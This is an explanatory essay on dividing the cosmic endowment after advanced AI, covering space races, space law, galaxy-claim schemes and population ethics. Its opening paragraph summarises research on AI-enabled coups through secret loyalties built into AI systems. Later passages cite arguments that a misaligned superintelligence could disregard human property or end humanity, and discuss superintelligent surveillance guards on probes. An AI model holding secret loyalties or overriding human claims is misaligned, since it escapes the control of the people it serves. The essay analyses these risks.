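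A national victory could also benefit only a few people. *How to make the future better* summarises research by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how AI could help people stage coups. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to institutions, someone could give the systems secret loyalties, or a small group could keep the most useful military and strategic capabilities for itself. Obedient AI makes all of these easier because it could replace soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI.

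### Would the lead carry over to other stars?

Owning most of the solar system would not by itself secure the rest of the endowment, because launching the first probes takes little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion fleet, which travels at 80% of light speed, would take six hours of a full Dyson swarm's output to launch. A rival with a thousandth of that output could launch the same fleet in about eight months. To keep the stars for itself, the leading country or company would have to destroy its rivals' launchers or stop them from being built.

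Over long distances, speed matters more than a head start. Suppose one probe travels at 99% of light speed and another at 99.9%. Reaching the higher speed takes about 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram. On a journey of a million light years, ignoring the expansion of space, the faster probe saves about 9,000 years, so it could leave thousands of years later and still arrive first. On the way to Alpha Centauri, it would save only two weeks. A country or company with a short head start could therefore reach the nearest stars first but lose distant galaxies to a rival with slightly faster probes.

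Arriving first is also worth little unless the settlers can hold what they take. A newly landed replicator would be vulnerable to a rival that landed soon afterwards. Once the first replicator had built a Dyson swarm, it could defend itself with the power of a whole star. An attacker 100 light years away would see only the defences as they were a century earlier, and its weapons would take at least another century to arrive. These are good reasons to expect defence to have the advantage in mature systems. If attack proved easier, the largest industrial power could take territory from earlier arrivals.

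Competition could also destroy much of what the settlers wanted. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlers who land at a star or other source of material, build an industry there and launch "seeds" to the next one. In the model, nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed places, so whoever lands first keeps them. Hanson assumes that settlers vary in what they want, each colony decides for itself, and expansion goes on long enough for the fastest settlers to dominate the frontier.

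The number of successful offspring per colony is

**G = N / A**

where N is the number of seeds it launches and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. If G were above 1 at the frontier, some colonies could accept fewer offspring in return for moving faster. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until G equals 1. Each frontier colony then puts everything into launching seeds, and on average only one survives to found another colony.

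Settlers would give up almost anything for tougher seeds. If only one in a trillion ordinary seeds arrives, settlers would do equally well by sending a million seeds that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are twice as tough again. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks. The settlers use up whatever supports rapid growth, and those who fall behind rush to catch up with the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations.

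A simpler model, from the economist Gordon Tullock, shows how large the waste could be. Each of n equal competitors chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize's value, which is half for two competitors and 90% for ten.

There are good reasons to expect less waste than this among the galaxies. Near the speed of light, extra energy adds very little speed, although settlers could still spend it on armour or more probes. The reachable universe is also finite if the standard cosmology is right, so the race would end. Settlers who wanted flourishing societies could race as hard as anyone else and then build those societies with whatever they had captured. The instructions for doing so would add almost nothing to a probe's weight, and error-correcting codes could stop them from changing during copying. Hanson's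 result is more likely if many factions expand without any agreement and the values of settlers at the frontier drift towards speed for its own sake. Monopoly has a real advantage here because a single owner would have no reason to race, but rivals could avoid the same waste by agreeing on borders before launch.

### What the law says now

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds the United States, China and Russia. It lets all countries explore and use space, and makes each responsible for what its companies do there. But no country may appropriate outer space or any celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or "by any other means". A country therefore can't lawfully claim Mercury, but it's unclear under the treaty whether someone could take Mercury apart and own the pieces.

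A 2015 US law lets citizens own and sell resources they extract in space, but disclaims any national sovereignty over the places those resources come from. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. In 2020 the United States launched the Artemis Accords, a non-binding agreement that more than 50 countries have signed, though China and Russia have not. The accords state that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" and provide for temporary safety zones around operations. The 1979 Moon Agreement, by contrast, treats the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, China and Russia have not joined it.

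None of these rules limits how much one actor may extract or how much sunlight it may collect. Under the American interpretation, a company could legally mine asteroids, build solar collectors from the metal and use the power to mine more. The Outer Space Treaty also allows Golden Dome, because it bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit but not conventional interceptors.

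Pressure on the rules grew in 2026, as defence companies sought to build the interceptors. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2026) describes dramatic increases in satellites, debris and geopolitical competition, and says private companies are transforming a field that superpower governments used to dominate. A United Nations working group has until 2027 to propose non-binding principles for the use of space resources. Any country can leave the Outer Space Treaty with one year's notice. If that country's industry in space doubled every month, the industry could grow about 4,000-fold in that time.

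## How could people divide the resources among themselves?

An equal division of the affectable universe among the 8 billion people alive today would give each of them about two and a half galaxies. Whether they could sell those galaxies would matter almost as much as how many they received, because free trade could make an equal division very unequal. A division would last only if owners could enforce it across distances that light takes millions of years to cross, and if AI systems respected human claims. Writers on the subject disagree about how likely AI systems are to do so.

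### Equal claims that people can sell

One detailed scheme comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance describe how people might share out the universe. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept this material out of the main text because they worried that talk of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

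Each person in the scheme receives a claim to roughly a ten-billionth of the endowment, or about two galaxies, and can trade it for assets on Earth. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critical reply on LessWrong, describes several variations from the supplement and epilogue. People might have to wait before selling, though the supplement calls even this somewhat paternalistic. A tenth of the resources might go to people who behaved altruistically. People might also receive the endowment in stages, with a tenth now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium and so on.

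These are the main options:

| Scheme | Who gets what | When | Can holders sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal claims, as in *AI 2040* | About two galaxies each | At once | Yes, perhaps after a wait |
| Equal claims for life | About two galaxies each | At once | No |
| Auction for money | Most goes to the highest bidders | At once | Yes |
| Division by present wealth | One galaxy per $25,000 of assets | At once | Yes |
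| Release in stages | Each round has its own rules | Over centuries or longer | Depends on the round |
| Reserve for altruists or moral causes | A fixed part, such as a tenth | Once someone has chosen the recipients | Depends on the rules |

To keep an auction from favouring the rich, the organisers could give everyone the same number of tokens and accept nothing else as payment. Someone who wanted to stay in touch with Earth might then spend every token on one nearby star. Someone who wanted as much matter as possible might get dozens of galaxies near the edge of the reachable universe, because few others would bid for them. An auction like this would suit people better than handing out identical parcels, since a nearby galaxy and one 16 billion light years away have very different uses.

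*AI 2040* accepts that under its scheme rich people could buy up other people's galaxies. This would create a permanent underclass, although its members would be rich by today's standards. The LessWrong reply objects that this is a policy choice. It compares the scheme to the privatisation of state companies in post-Soviet Russia, when ordinary citizens received shares and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control within a decade.

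The comparison is imperfect because many Russians sold when they badly needed money. In *AI 2040*, every person's yearly dividend from the AI economy reaches $1.6 million in 2035, so few would have to sell a galaxy to pay for food. One commenter on *AI 2040* doubts that most people would sell, because buyers on Earth might not have enough money to tempt more than a small minority, and even people with little interest in space might want to see what became of their part of it. But a claim lasts for billions of years, and a single careless decision to sell it during that time would be permanent.

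### Claims that nobody can sell

The LessWrong reply proposes making the claims inalienable, so owners could not sell them, borrow against them or lease them out for a thousand years. Many countries already ban the sale of organs, and American law prevents people from signing away their Social Security benefits. The reply argues that such a rule is especially justified for resources that determine how long someone can live. The next section examines this argument.

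A ban on sales would also block trades that benefit both sides. Someone content with life on Earth might have no use for two galaxies, while a neighbour might want to fill them with flourishing societies. One reply is that nearly everyone would find some use for their share, even if they only mined it and sent the output home. But nearly 90% of the affectable universe is too far away for anything to be sent back.

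A narrower ban would provide much of the same protection. If each person had one star they could never sell but could trade everything else, nobody could gamble away their livelihood, and the protected stars would make up less than a trillionth of Ord's 10^22 stars. But the richest people could still gain control of almost all the rest, so this compromise would appeal only to those who worry more about poverty than about concentrated power.

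Another commenter on the reply doubts that inequality could stay fixed even if the rules allowed it to. Property brings power, and the rich could use that power to change the law and take more. On this view, a good outcome is stable only if wealth is equal enough for society to keep preventing its concentration. Rich people have often used their money to get favourable laws. An AI system that enforced fixed rules would make this harder, but the rich might still have unusual influence over the initial rules.

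### Why present wealth might decide the result

People who own no property can still earn wages, which limits how much ownership determines income today. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that this limit will disappear once machines can do every job. Almost all income would then go to the owners of capital, and those who started richest, or who saved the most and invested best, would pull steadily further ahead. Trammell and Patel expect these people and their heirs to end up with nearly everything unless governments tax capital, which would require international cooperation because owners can move capital abroad.

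Small differences in returns would be enough to make wealth very unequal. Suppose two people start with equal wealth and never spend any, and one earns 10% a year while the other earns 9%. After a century the first has two and a half times as much, and after five centuries almost a hundred times as much.

Preventing poverty would be far easier than preventing this concentration, because giving away a very small share of the wealth could make everyone comfortable while leaving the ownership of the endowment almost unchanged. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people in other countries, their wealth would have to double 16 times before that 1% could provide the equivalent of $500,000 for everyone on Earth. If it doubled every three months, this would take four years.

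*AI 2040* says massive redistribution is politically out of reach, and a critic on LessWrong agrees. A commenter disagrees with both, arguing that people now defend inequality because it rewards hard work and makes markets function, and that neither reason would apply if AI did all the work. The commenter adds that many people oppose taxes on the rich because they hope to become rich themselves, and that they would lose this hope. It seems plausible that voters would change their minds for these reasons, but it is less clear that they would still have the power to insist on redistribution once their work no longer mattered to the economy.

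Expecting a permanent division could also do harm before the division happened. If people thought their holdings at the arrival of AGI would determine their share forever, they would have good reason to take reckless bets and to fight any safety measure that delayed their gains. *AI 2040*'s supplement notes that dividing the future by bargaining power would similarly encourage people to compete for position when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. Equal claims remove most of this incentive, but only if people who are wealthy early on cannot buy up others' claims later.

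A reserve for altruists is meant to encourage people to act altruistically. According to the LessWrong reply, it would probably fail, because people facing permanent inequality would concentrate on accumulating wealth, and anyone who did want a share of the reserve would try to score well on whatever measure of altruism the judges used. A billionaire could probably do that on most such measures. Setting resources aside for causes, such as research or the welfare of beings who own nothing, avoids judging people's characters, though someone would still have to choose the causes.

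### Leaving most of it until later

The LessWrong reply also proposes leaving most resources unallocated for a long time. People would now divide only the resources within 1,000 light years. Each further 1,000-light-year-thick shell would go to the winners of some future competition or civic process.

A sphere of that radius contains roughly ten million stars, or one for every 800 people, and only about 2 × 10^-22 of the affectable universe's volume, so a mistake in the first allocation would hardly matter. But about 16 million shells would remain. Probes near the speed of light would cross one every thousand years, so the process would need institutions far more durable than any people have built.

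*AI 2040*'s timetable has fewer rounds but longer waits. If each wait were ten times as long as the last, the final tenth would come after 10 billion years. By then, probes that had not already left could no longer reach 80% of the galaxies.

People could launch probes before agreeing on how to divide the resources. Ignoring the expansion of space, a probe travelling at 99% of light speed to a galaxy a billion light years away would arrive about 10 million years after a radio signal sent at the same time. People could therefore spend millions of years deciding who should own the galaxy and still radio the decision there before the probe arrives. Making sure the probe obeys the message is a problem of enforcement.

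Later rounds could also reward people for multiplying. A commenter on the LessWrong reply points out that if every person gets an equal claim in each round, someone could copy themselves to collect more. A digital mind that doubled its numbers 33 times would outnumber everyone alive today. The reply's author suggests counting all the copies as one person, and treating any attempt to force other descendants to share one's aims as a violation of their rights.

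This deals with a copy made the day before the count. It works less well for a copy who has lived separately for a thousand years and has as good a case for a share as anyone else. A rule could give each family line a fixed total to divide among its members, so that copying brought no gain. But people born into large families would then start with less, and the rounds would lose much of their purpose, which was to give later generations a fair chance.

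### What would a galaxy cost?

In early 2026 the world had about $500 trillion of assets, of which about $260 trillion was available to invest. If buyers spent all of it on 20 billion galaxies, the average price would be

**$500 trillion / 20 billion = $25,000**

or $13,000 if they spent only the investable part. Someone with the world's average wealth of about $60,000 could buy two galaxies. A billionaire could buy 40,000. Someone with $1,000 could afford a twenty-fifth of a galaxy, which is still about 20 billion stars.

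The price could be much lower, since many people would rather have something on Earth than a galaxy they will never see. Galaxies beyond the point of no return would be especially cheap. One estimate puts the floor at around $250 per galaxy, or 1% of world assets for the whole endowment. If galaxies sold for less than that, a later government would probably cancel the sale as unfair or shoot down the buyers' probes. At prices between the floor and the ceiling, a millionth of the endowment would cost $5 million to $500 million.

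The ceiling applies only if some authority sells the galaxies for assets people already own. If it gave them away, the galaxies would become part of the world's wealth, and people could trade one galaxy for another.

These prices also hold only if money invested today keeps its share of a vastly larger economy. That is doubtful, because an investor might be unable to buy into whatever grows fastest, and new ventures could dilute old holdings to almost nothing. Over long periods, the people who manage fortunes also tend to end up with the money. Nobody can yet buy a galaxy, and the price is best understood as a measure of how small today's wealth is compared with the endowment.

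### Would anyone's claim survive superintelligence?

In his January 2026 LessWrong post *On owning galaxies*, Simon Lermen wrote that the idea that owners of AI shares might one day own galaxies shows "a huge lack of imagination". He thinks it would be strange for property rights to survive, but not for humans to go extinct. He argues that people exist only because many specific conditions hold, and that a superintelligence could have many different goals that would end those conditions.

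In the discussion under *On owning galaxies*, Alexander defended the survival of property rights as one of several possible scenarios. He agrees that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned. An AI that cares about the moral good might redistribute all wealth, but he thinks such an AI is hard to build and that AI companies aren't trying to build one. He sees a strong possibility that AI will follow its developer's written specification in the spirit the company intended, as it mostly does now. Such an AI could well keep upholding existing laws, including property law.

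In his blog essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander describes a gentler way for property to disappear. Benevolent superintelligences might let the wealthy enjoy their status for a generation or two before gradually evening out wealth. He is not optimistic, because companies would have to tell their AI systems to act on the AIs' own moral judgement.

Lermen and Alexander disagree less than their tone suggests, since both think misaligned AI would make the claims worthless. They disagree about how likely the remaining cases are. Anyone buying AI shares today in the hope of owning galaxies should multiply the expected holding by the chance that alignment succeeds, governments honour old claims, and the shares keep their value through the transition. Governments have a different reason to care, because if alignment succeeds in the ordinary sense that AI systems follow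 instructions, the property rules those systems inherit could decide who controls most of the universe.

Property could also stop giving its owners power, even if no one abolished it. Capital earns a return because production needs it, and this gives its owners bargaining power. If a small machine with the right instructions could build anything from raw rock, an old factory would be worth little. Matter and energy would still be scarce, though, and a faction that controlled a large part of the solar system's industry could defend its claims by force if the law no longer protected them.

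### A guard on every probe

Force is a poor way to punish theft between galaxies. News of an invasion in Andromeda would take 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way, and a fleet sent in response would take at least as long to get there. Past empires held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship once took from England to Australia. A message to the nearest star takes 17 times as long.

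Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes to prevent violations at their source by putting a superintelligent guard on every probe that leaves the solar system. *AI 2040*'s supplement briefly mentions the same idea. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that protects people and their property and does little else.

The guard would always be the strongest power in its colony. It would watch the growth of industry, check new AI systems, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the guard on board. It would enforce a short universal code and otherwise let the inhabitants govern themselves. It might also collect taxes for public goods, such as research or defence against aliens.

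Forethought has three harms in mind that a single colony could impose on everyone else:

- Settlers might race to claim territory and waste much of it as fuel, as in Hanson's model of the burning commons.
- A colony might cause a disaster on the scale of galaxies. For example, it might trigger vacuum decay, which would destroy all matter inside a bubble expanding at the speed of light.
- A cruel or misguided colony might create suffering on an enormous scale, and its neighbours could do nothing about it if defence were much easier than attack.

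The case for guards depends heavily on the number of colonies. If each of N colonies has an independent chance q of causing such a harm at some point in its history, then

**expected number of harmful colonies = N × q**

If people settled 10^22 stars and each colony had a one-in-a-trillion chance of being harmful, the expected number of harmful colonies would be 10 billion. Forethought wants that number to be far below one, so each colony's chance would have to be well below one in 10^22.

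The calculation applies to racing and cruelty, because each colony makes its own choices. It does not show that vacuum decay is likely, since physics may rule it out everywhere. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that a technologically mature civilisation could trigger it deliberately. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* discusses this and other dangers that one settlement could pose to all. If any of these dangers is real, punishment after the event would be useless, and every colony would have to be guarded.

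Guards could also help honest people trade. Suppose someone on Earth agrees to run computations for a partner in Andromeda in return for a similar favour there. From a distance, neither can tell what the other's computers are doing, and a cheat in Andromeda could go undetected for more than two million years. A local guard could check the computers and enforce the contract.

### What could go wrong with the guards

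Forethought calls its proposal a lock-in event. A code that covered too much and was hard to change could stop moral progress for billions of years. Settlers would find ways around a code that covered too little, and the wrong people could take control of one that was easy to change. Legitimate authorities could send updates, but as space expands, the most distant colonies would eventually stop receiving them.

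Even a short code would be hard to write. *AI 2040*'s supplement bans slavery and torture everywhere but says an advanced AI might have to think hard about exactly what counts as either. Commenters on the scenario also disagree about whether such bans are enough. One commenter does not want to give large parts of the universe to religious or secular fanatics. Another replies that agreeing to tolerate each other has worked better than wars over religion, and expects dogmatic settlers to change their views within a few thousand years at most. But believers could ask their AI systems to keep them faithful, and others might copy them if this became a way to show devotion. How religions changed in the past may then be a poor guide to how they will change in the future.

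A flaw shared by every guard would endanger every colony at once. Using several designs would reduce that risk but increase the chance that at least one was defective. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. With one design, the chance that every colony is exposed is 1%. With ten, the chance that all are flawed is almost zero, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 9.6%. Variety is better if the main fear is guards turning on the people they protect, because most colonies would survive. If the main fear is vacuum decay, a single well-tested design is safer, because one failure could destroy everything within its reach.

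The guards would also have to watch people closely, perhaps monitoring every large industrial site in every star system, which some people would regard as a serious loss of freedom. Forethought suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other. Most lives might be lived after that, but nothing would then prevent a colony from creating mass suffering.

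Forethought would probably oppose the scheme unless there were strong guarantees that the guards could enforce only the narrow code. No one can give such guarantees today, and Forethought would not trust any present government with this kind of surveillance. It also wants careful reflection before anyone settles the final code, even if this delays expansion. The guards would have to travel on the first probe capable of winning a race or causing a disaster, because guards sent later might never catch up with it.

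A commenter on *A nightwatchman on every probe* would rather have society experiment than rely on reflection alone. It could raise everyone's resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and then raise them tenfold again. The commenter expects about seven more steps before people have their full share of the Sun's output, but measured by energy alone, it would take about 13 steps from today's consumption. This is a sensible way to find problems that appear within one solar system, though it could not show how colonies behave when they are millions of years apart.

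*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes starting with a guard on Earth, as the main part of a treaty between the United States and China to avoid a race to superintelligence. People would then have some experience of such a system before they sent copies to other stars. But the two governments would have to accept a power above themselves, and neither has shown much sign of wanting to.

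### Agreeing now or waiting

Agreement may be easiest while nobody knows who will be ahead. Two countries that each have an even chance of leading can both prefer an equal split to a gamble. Once one of them has 99% of the industry in space, it has much less reason to share. The United States, which currently leads, is already claiming rights in space. Its president asserted a right to develop and settle the solar system under US law, according to *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (Dinner 2026, Space.com).

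An early agreement could also lock in the wrong rules. In 1494, less than two years after Columbus first crossed the Atlantic, Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas. It drew a line through the ocean 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde islands and gave new lands west of the line to Spain and those east of it to Portugal. Neither country knew the shape of the Americas or consulted the people who lived there. France, England and the Netherlands later ignored the line. Spain and Portugal also needed a second treaty in 1529, because the first had not set a boundary on the other side of the globe.

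The treaty did help two rivals avoid a war over the Atlantic, and one of its effects, that Brazilians speak Portuguese, has lasted for five centuries. A division of space between the United States and China could have the same strengths and weaknesses. In *AI 2040*, the other countries join the agreement on AI without real votes. They might have little power to resist a division of the stars at first, but some could become strong enough to reject it. Future people and digital minds would have no say in the division.

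The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Space governance* that early work could make irreversible mistakes less likely, but finds the path to making a difference "much less clear and robust" than in its top recommended areas.

MacAskill, who lists deep space governance among his priorities in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, favours temporary rules. For example, countries could agree that nobody will send settlers beyond the solar system for a century. Only about one in 50 million reachable galaxies would move out of reach in that time, and people would learn much more about the technology and what they wanted. A temporary ban is also easier to accept than a permanent division, because nobody has to give up a claim forever.

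Temporary rules would have to limit what anyone could take within the solar system, as well as ban leaving it. If they only banned leaving, the leader could use the time to seize unowned resources closer to home, a danger MacAskill raises in *How to make the future better*.

Much would also depend on what happened when the rules expired. If they lapsed, the strongest party could refuse to negotiate and wait for a free-for-all. If the treaty provided for equal shares unless everyone agreed on something else, the strongest party would have to offer the others a deal they preferred to equal shares. It would also need a reason not to abandon the treaty before the rules expired.

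## Is a small share a large loss?

How much humanity would lose by holding only a small share depends on what makes a future good, which we can't learn from astronomy. It depends above all on whether extra people, longer lives and larger minds keep adding value. If value rises in proportion to resources, a humanity that kept one galaxy out of 20 billion would lose almost everything it could have achieved, however pleasant life there was. But it would lose almost nothing if modest resources can provide most of what matters.

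### What one galaxy would be worth

Ord's middle estimate of 10^22 stars in the affectable universe gives an average galaxy about 500 billion. If S is the number of stars humanity holds, and it uses them all equally well, three simple formulas for value are:

- **linear:** v = S / 10^22
- **logarithmic:** v = log S / log 10^22
- **low ceiling:** v = 1 − e^(−1.6 × S)

The whole endowment is worth 1 under each formula. Linear values mean that every star adds the same amount, while logarithmic values mean that every tenfold increase in the number of stars does. The 1.6 in the last formula makes one star worth 80% of the maximum. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* uses that value as an illustration for a flourishing society confined to the Solar System.

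| Humanity's holding | Linear | Logarithmic | Low ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 10^-22 | 0 | 80% |
| One galaxy | 5 × 10^-11 | 53% | almost 100% |
| 1% of all stars | 1% | 91% | almost 100% |
| Half of all stars | 50% | 99% | almost 100% |

With Ord's low estimate of 10^21 stars, the logarithmic value of a galaxy would be 51% instead of 53%. The choice of unit matters more. Counting in stars gives a single star no value, which is hard to believe. If the unit is the sunlight that falls on Earth, one star is worth 30% and one galaxy 67%.

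Someone who values resources linearly should give up a guaranteed galaxy for a one-in-10-billion chance of the whole endowment, even if losing meant extinction, because the gamble has twice the expected value.

### Missing people and shortened lives

Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* concerns people who never exist. On the assumptions he later used for digital minds, 10^22 stars could support about 10^60 lives of a century each, and one galaxy could support 5 × 10^49. If humanity settled only one galaxy, about 20 billion possible lives would never happen for every life lived there.

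Another version of the argument, which Nesov makes in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, is that a small share of matter would limit how far the survivors' minds could grow and how long they could live. The LessWrong reply to *AI 2040* applies this to unequal ownership, where someone with one galaxy would die roughly 1,000 times sooner than someone with 1,000. Extra years of life may keep mattering to the owner long after extra rooms in a mansion would have stopped.

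The limit would be generous by Bostrom's figures. One star could power about 10^65 computer operations over its lifetime, and a human-sized mind would use about 3 × 10^25 a year. One star would therefore give each of today's 8 billion people 4 × 10^29 years of thought. One galaxy would give each person 2 × 10^41 years, and the whole endowment 4 × 10^51.

The difference between these numbers matters in proportion to its size only if a person's later years are about as good as the first. Someone who changed a little every century might eventually have nothing in common with the person they were at the start. But if people still enjoyed life after 10^29 years and wanted more of it, having lived a long time would not make death any less of a loss to them.

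A larger mind would get fewer years from the same share of a star. A mind 10^24 times the size of a human one would get about 400,000 years from its share of a single star. Signal delays would also limit a mind's size, because signals between parts around different stars would take years. Billions of people would have to share a single star, while a galaxy could provide about 60 stars for each person alive today. Nesov's worry about stunted growth is therefore much stronger for a star than for a galaxy, unless the population grows enormously.

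The LessWrong reply adds that people in rich countries still die of poverty, for example because they can't get medicine or housing. This is a good reason not to assume that being "rich by today's standards" is enough. But those people die because they don't receive help that exists. If a superintelligence used humanity's share as well as physics allows, people would die from lack of resources only when the share ran out or when others held too much of it.

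### If creating people adds no value

The argument about missing people depends on a disputed view in population ethics. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that a totalist view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, naturally implies that early extinction is enormously bad. The implications of person-affecting views are less clear. On a strict version, an empty galaxy harms nobody, because the people who might have lived there don't exist to be worse off.

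The argument about lifespans survives this objection, since it concerns people who do exist. If nothing puts a ceiling on total value, the possibilities are:

| | Extra years and larger minds always add as much | A long enough life leaves little to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Creating happy people adds value | Large loss | Large loss |
| Creating happy people adds no value | Large loss | Small loss |

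To accept a small share, someone who denies that adding new people has value must therefore also think that one person can benefit only so much.

Person-affecting views have a well-known difficulty. If having a child with a good life is exactly as good as having no child, and so is having a child with an even better life, then the two births must be equally good. Yet the second is clearly better. Defenders can reply that having a child and having none are not comparable in this way, but then they cannot rank many choices about the far future.

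Many people who see no value in creating happy lives still think it is bad to create miserable ones. On that view, settling another galaxy can do harm by creating miserable people but can do no good by creating happy ones, so a small share might be better than a large one.

### The case that a little is enough

Most people want health, freedom, good company and something interesting to do, for themselves and others, and hardly anyone wants to control a galaxy. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" that would meet these wants. About a hundred billion people would be alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live as they choose on Earth or beyond it. Science would advance safely, bargaining would replace war, and animals and artificial minds would suffer very little.

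The paper reports an intuition that no future could be good enough to justify trading this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Anyone who shares the intuition must think the utopia has at least a thousandth of the value of the best possible future, though that is far from most of it. But linear values would give the utopia at most about 10^-22 of the maximum, which is at least about 10^19 times less than the intuition requires.

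A ceiling on value also avoids an odd implication of linear values, that a large enough prize can justify any sacrifice for a tiny chance of winning it.

However, what people want for themselves is weak evidence that the value of resources has a ceiling. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers people whose personal wants run out but whose moral aims don't. Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln x + 0.001y, where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral causes. They spend everything on themselves until x reaches 1,000, then give every further unit to moral causes. With a billion units, this rather selfish person gives away 99.9999%. Losing a galaxy would still matter to them, even if they had no personal use for it, because they could have spent its resources on those causes.

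Intuitions about utopia may also be misleading. Forethought compares them to the hedonic treadmill, in which people expect one more improvement to make life nearly perfect, then want another once they have it. People who had lived in the common-sense utopia for a while might see it as merely a good start. They might also never notice what was missing, since they would never meet the people who could have lived in other galaxies. People are bad at feeling the difference between very large numbers, so a failure to care much more about 10^50 happy lives than about 10^11 may come from a limit of imagination.

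### Where to put the ceiling

*Beyond Existential Risk* raises three objections to a ceiling on value. One is that if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, the value of helping someone today depends on how well distant strangers are doing. Evidence that an ancient civilisation was happier than historians thought, or that aliens are flourishing beyond our reach, would then be a reason to care less about humanity's future. The paper considers this absurd. That does seem right for welfare, since somebody's pain matters just as much whether or not aliens are happy. The objection is weaker for variety, because a new style of music might reasonably be worth less if a million similar ones already existed.

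Another objection is that a ceiling on value may make no practical difference. The universe is probably far larger than the part humanity can reach, so humanity can change its total value only slightly. Over such a small range, the curve relating value to resources is almost straight, so even someone who believed in a ceiling would treat value as roughly linear in humanity's resources.

This reply works for some curves but not others. Let T be the total flourishing in the universe, measured in stars' worth, and suppose 10^30 stars' worth exists elsewhere. Both curves in this table would give one star 80% of the maximum if nothing existed elsewhere.

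| Curve | Gain from one galaxy, as a fraction of the gain from the whole endowment |
|---|---|
| T / (T + 0.25) | 5 × 10^-11 |
| 1 − e^(−1.6 × T) | almost 100% |

The objection works against many ceilings but not all of them. The first curve flattens slowly, and with a vast background it gives the same answer as linear values. The second flattens so fast that it has the same shape wherever one starts, so the background makes both gains tiny but leaves their ratio unchanged. The hyperbolic tangent, the paper's example of a bounded function, behaves like the second curve if its ceiling is this low.

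A defender could instead apply the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes. Forethought objects that this can lead someone to choose an option that is worse in every respect that matters impartially. Suppose the rest of the universe contains 0 or 10 units of value, with equal odds. A safe plan adds 5 units either way, for a total of 5 or 15. A risky plan adds 16 units if the rest is empty and destroys 4 if it isn't, for a total of 16 or 6. Even odds of 6 or 16 are better for the universe than even odds of 5 or 15, but someone who counts only humanity's contribution, and sees little value in anything beyond 5 units, would choose the safe plan.

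The remaining objection is that the badness of suffering doesn't seem to have a limit, even if the value of happiness does. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which all the Solar System's resources support beings in agony. A new technology would either make this hell ten times larger or end it painlessly. If the larger hell is ten times as bad, one should use the technology only when the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (The paper mistakenly reverses the threshold, giving it as a chance below 10%.) That seems about right, even though a utopia ten times larger doesn't seem ten times better.

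Suppose there is a low limit on how good the future could be but no limit on how bad. If one star can provide most of the good there could ever be, then turning all 10^22 stars to suffering would be roughly 10^22 times as bad as utopia is good. Human survival would then have negative expected value if the chance of that outcome were much above one in 10^22, which is a strange conclusion for a view that appeals mainly because it seems like common sense.

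If there is a low ceiling on how much happiness is worth having, humanity might reach nearly all of it with one galaxy. But if the AI systems that held the rest of the universe's resources devoted even one part in 10^22 of them to suffering, that could cancel most of the good. Someone who believes in a low ceiling can therefore be relaxed about humanity's share only if whoever holds the remainder does almost no harm with it.

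A larger share could even score lower than a smaller one. Suppose value has a floor as far below zero as its ceiling is above zero, and good and bad are added up separately. If one part in 10^22 of each holding goes to suffering, the full endowment contains a star's worth of suffering and scores about 20% of the maximum, while a single galaxy scores almost 100%.

### When people are unsure which view is right

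If someone gives equal credence to linear values and to a low ceiling, the value of one galaxy depends on how they scale the two views against each other. A natural choice is to value the whole endowment at 1 on both views and take the average, which makes one galaxy worth about 50% of the whole. If the two views instead agree on the value of one star, the endowment is worth 10^22 stars on the linear view and 1.25 stars on the low-ceiling view. The linear view then dominates the average, and one galaxy falls back to 5 × 10^-11 of the whole.

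Forethought rejects the first method because its results depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Under the first method, that discovery alone should have removed nearly all the influence of linear values over familiar choices.

The second method gives a view more weight when its stakes are higher, so ever more extreme views can determine the result, however unlikely they are. Philosophers haven't agreed on a method, so someone who is unsure about the ceiling can't simply choose a midpoint between the views.

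### Could other universes matter more?

Wei Dai, who writes on LessWrong, has asked whether even the whole endowment might be too small to worry about. In his example, a total utilitarian and an egoist don't yet know how much computing the universe can support. They agree that the utilitarian will pay the egoist $1 million if the limit is low, and that the egoist will pay the utilitarian $100,000 if it is almost unimaginably high. The utilitarian accepts these poor terms because money could do so much more good if the limit is high.

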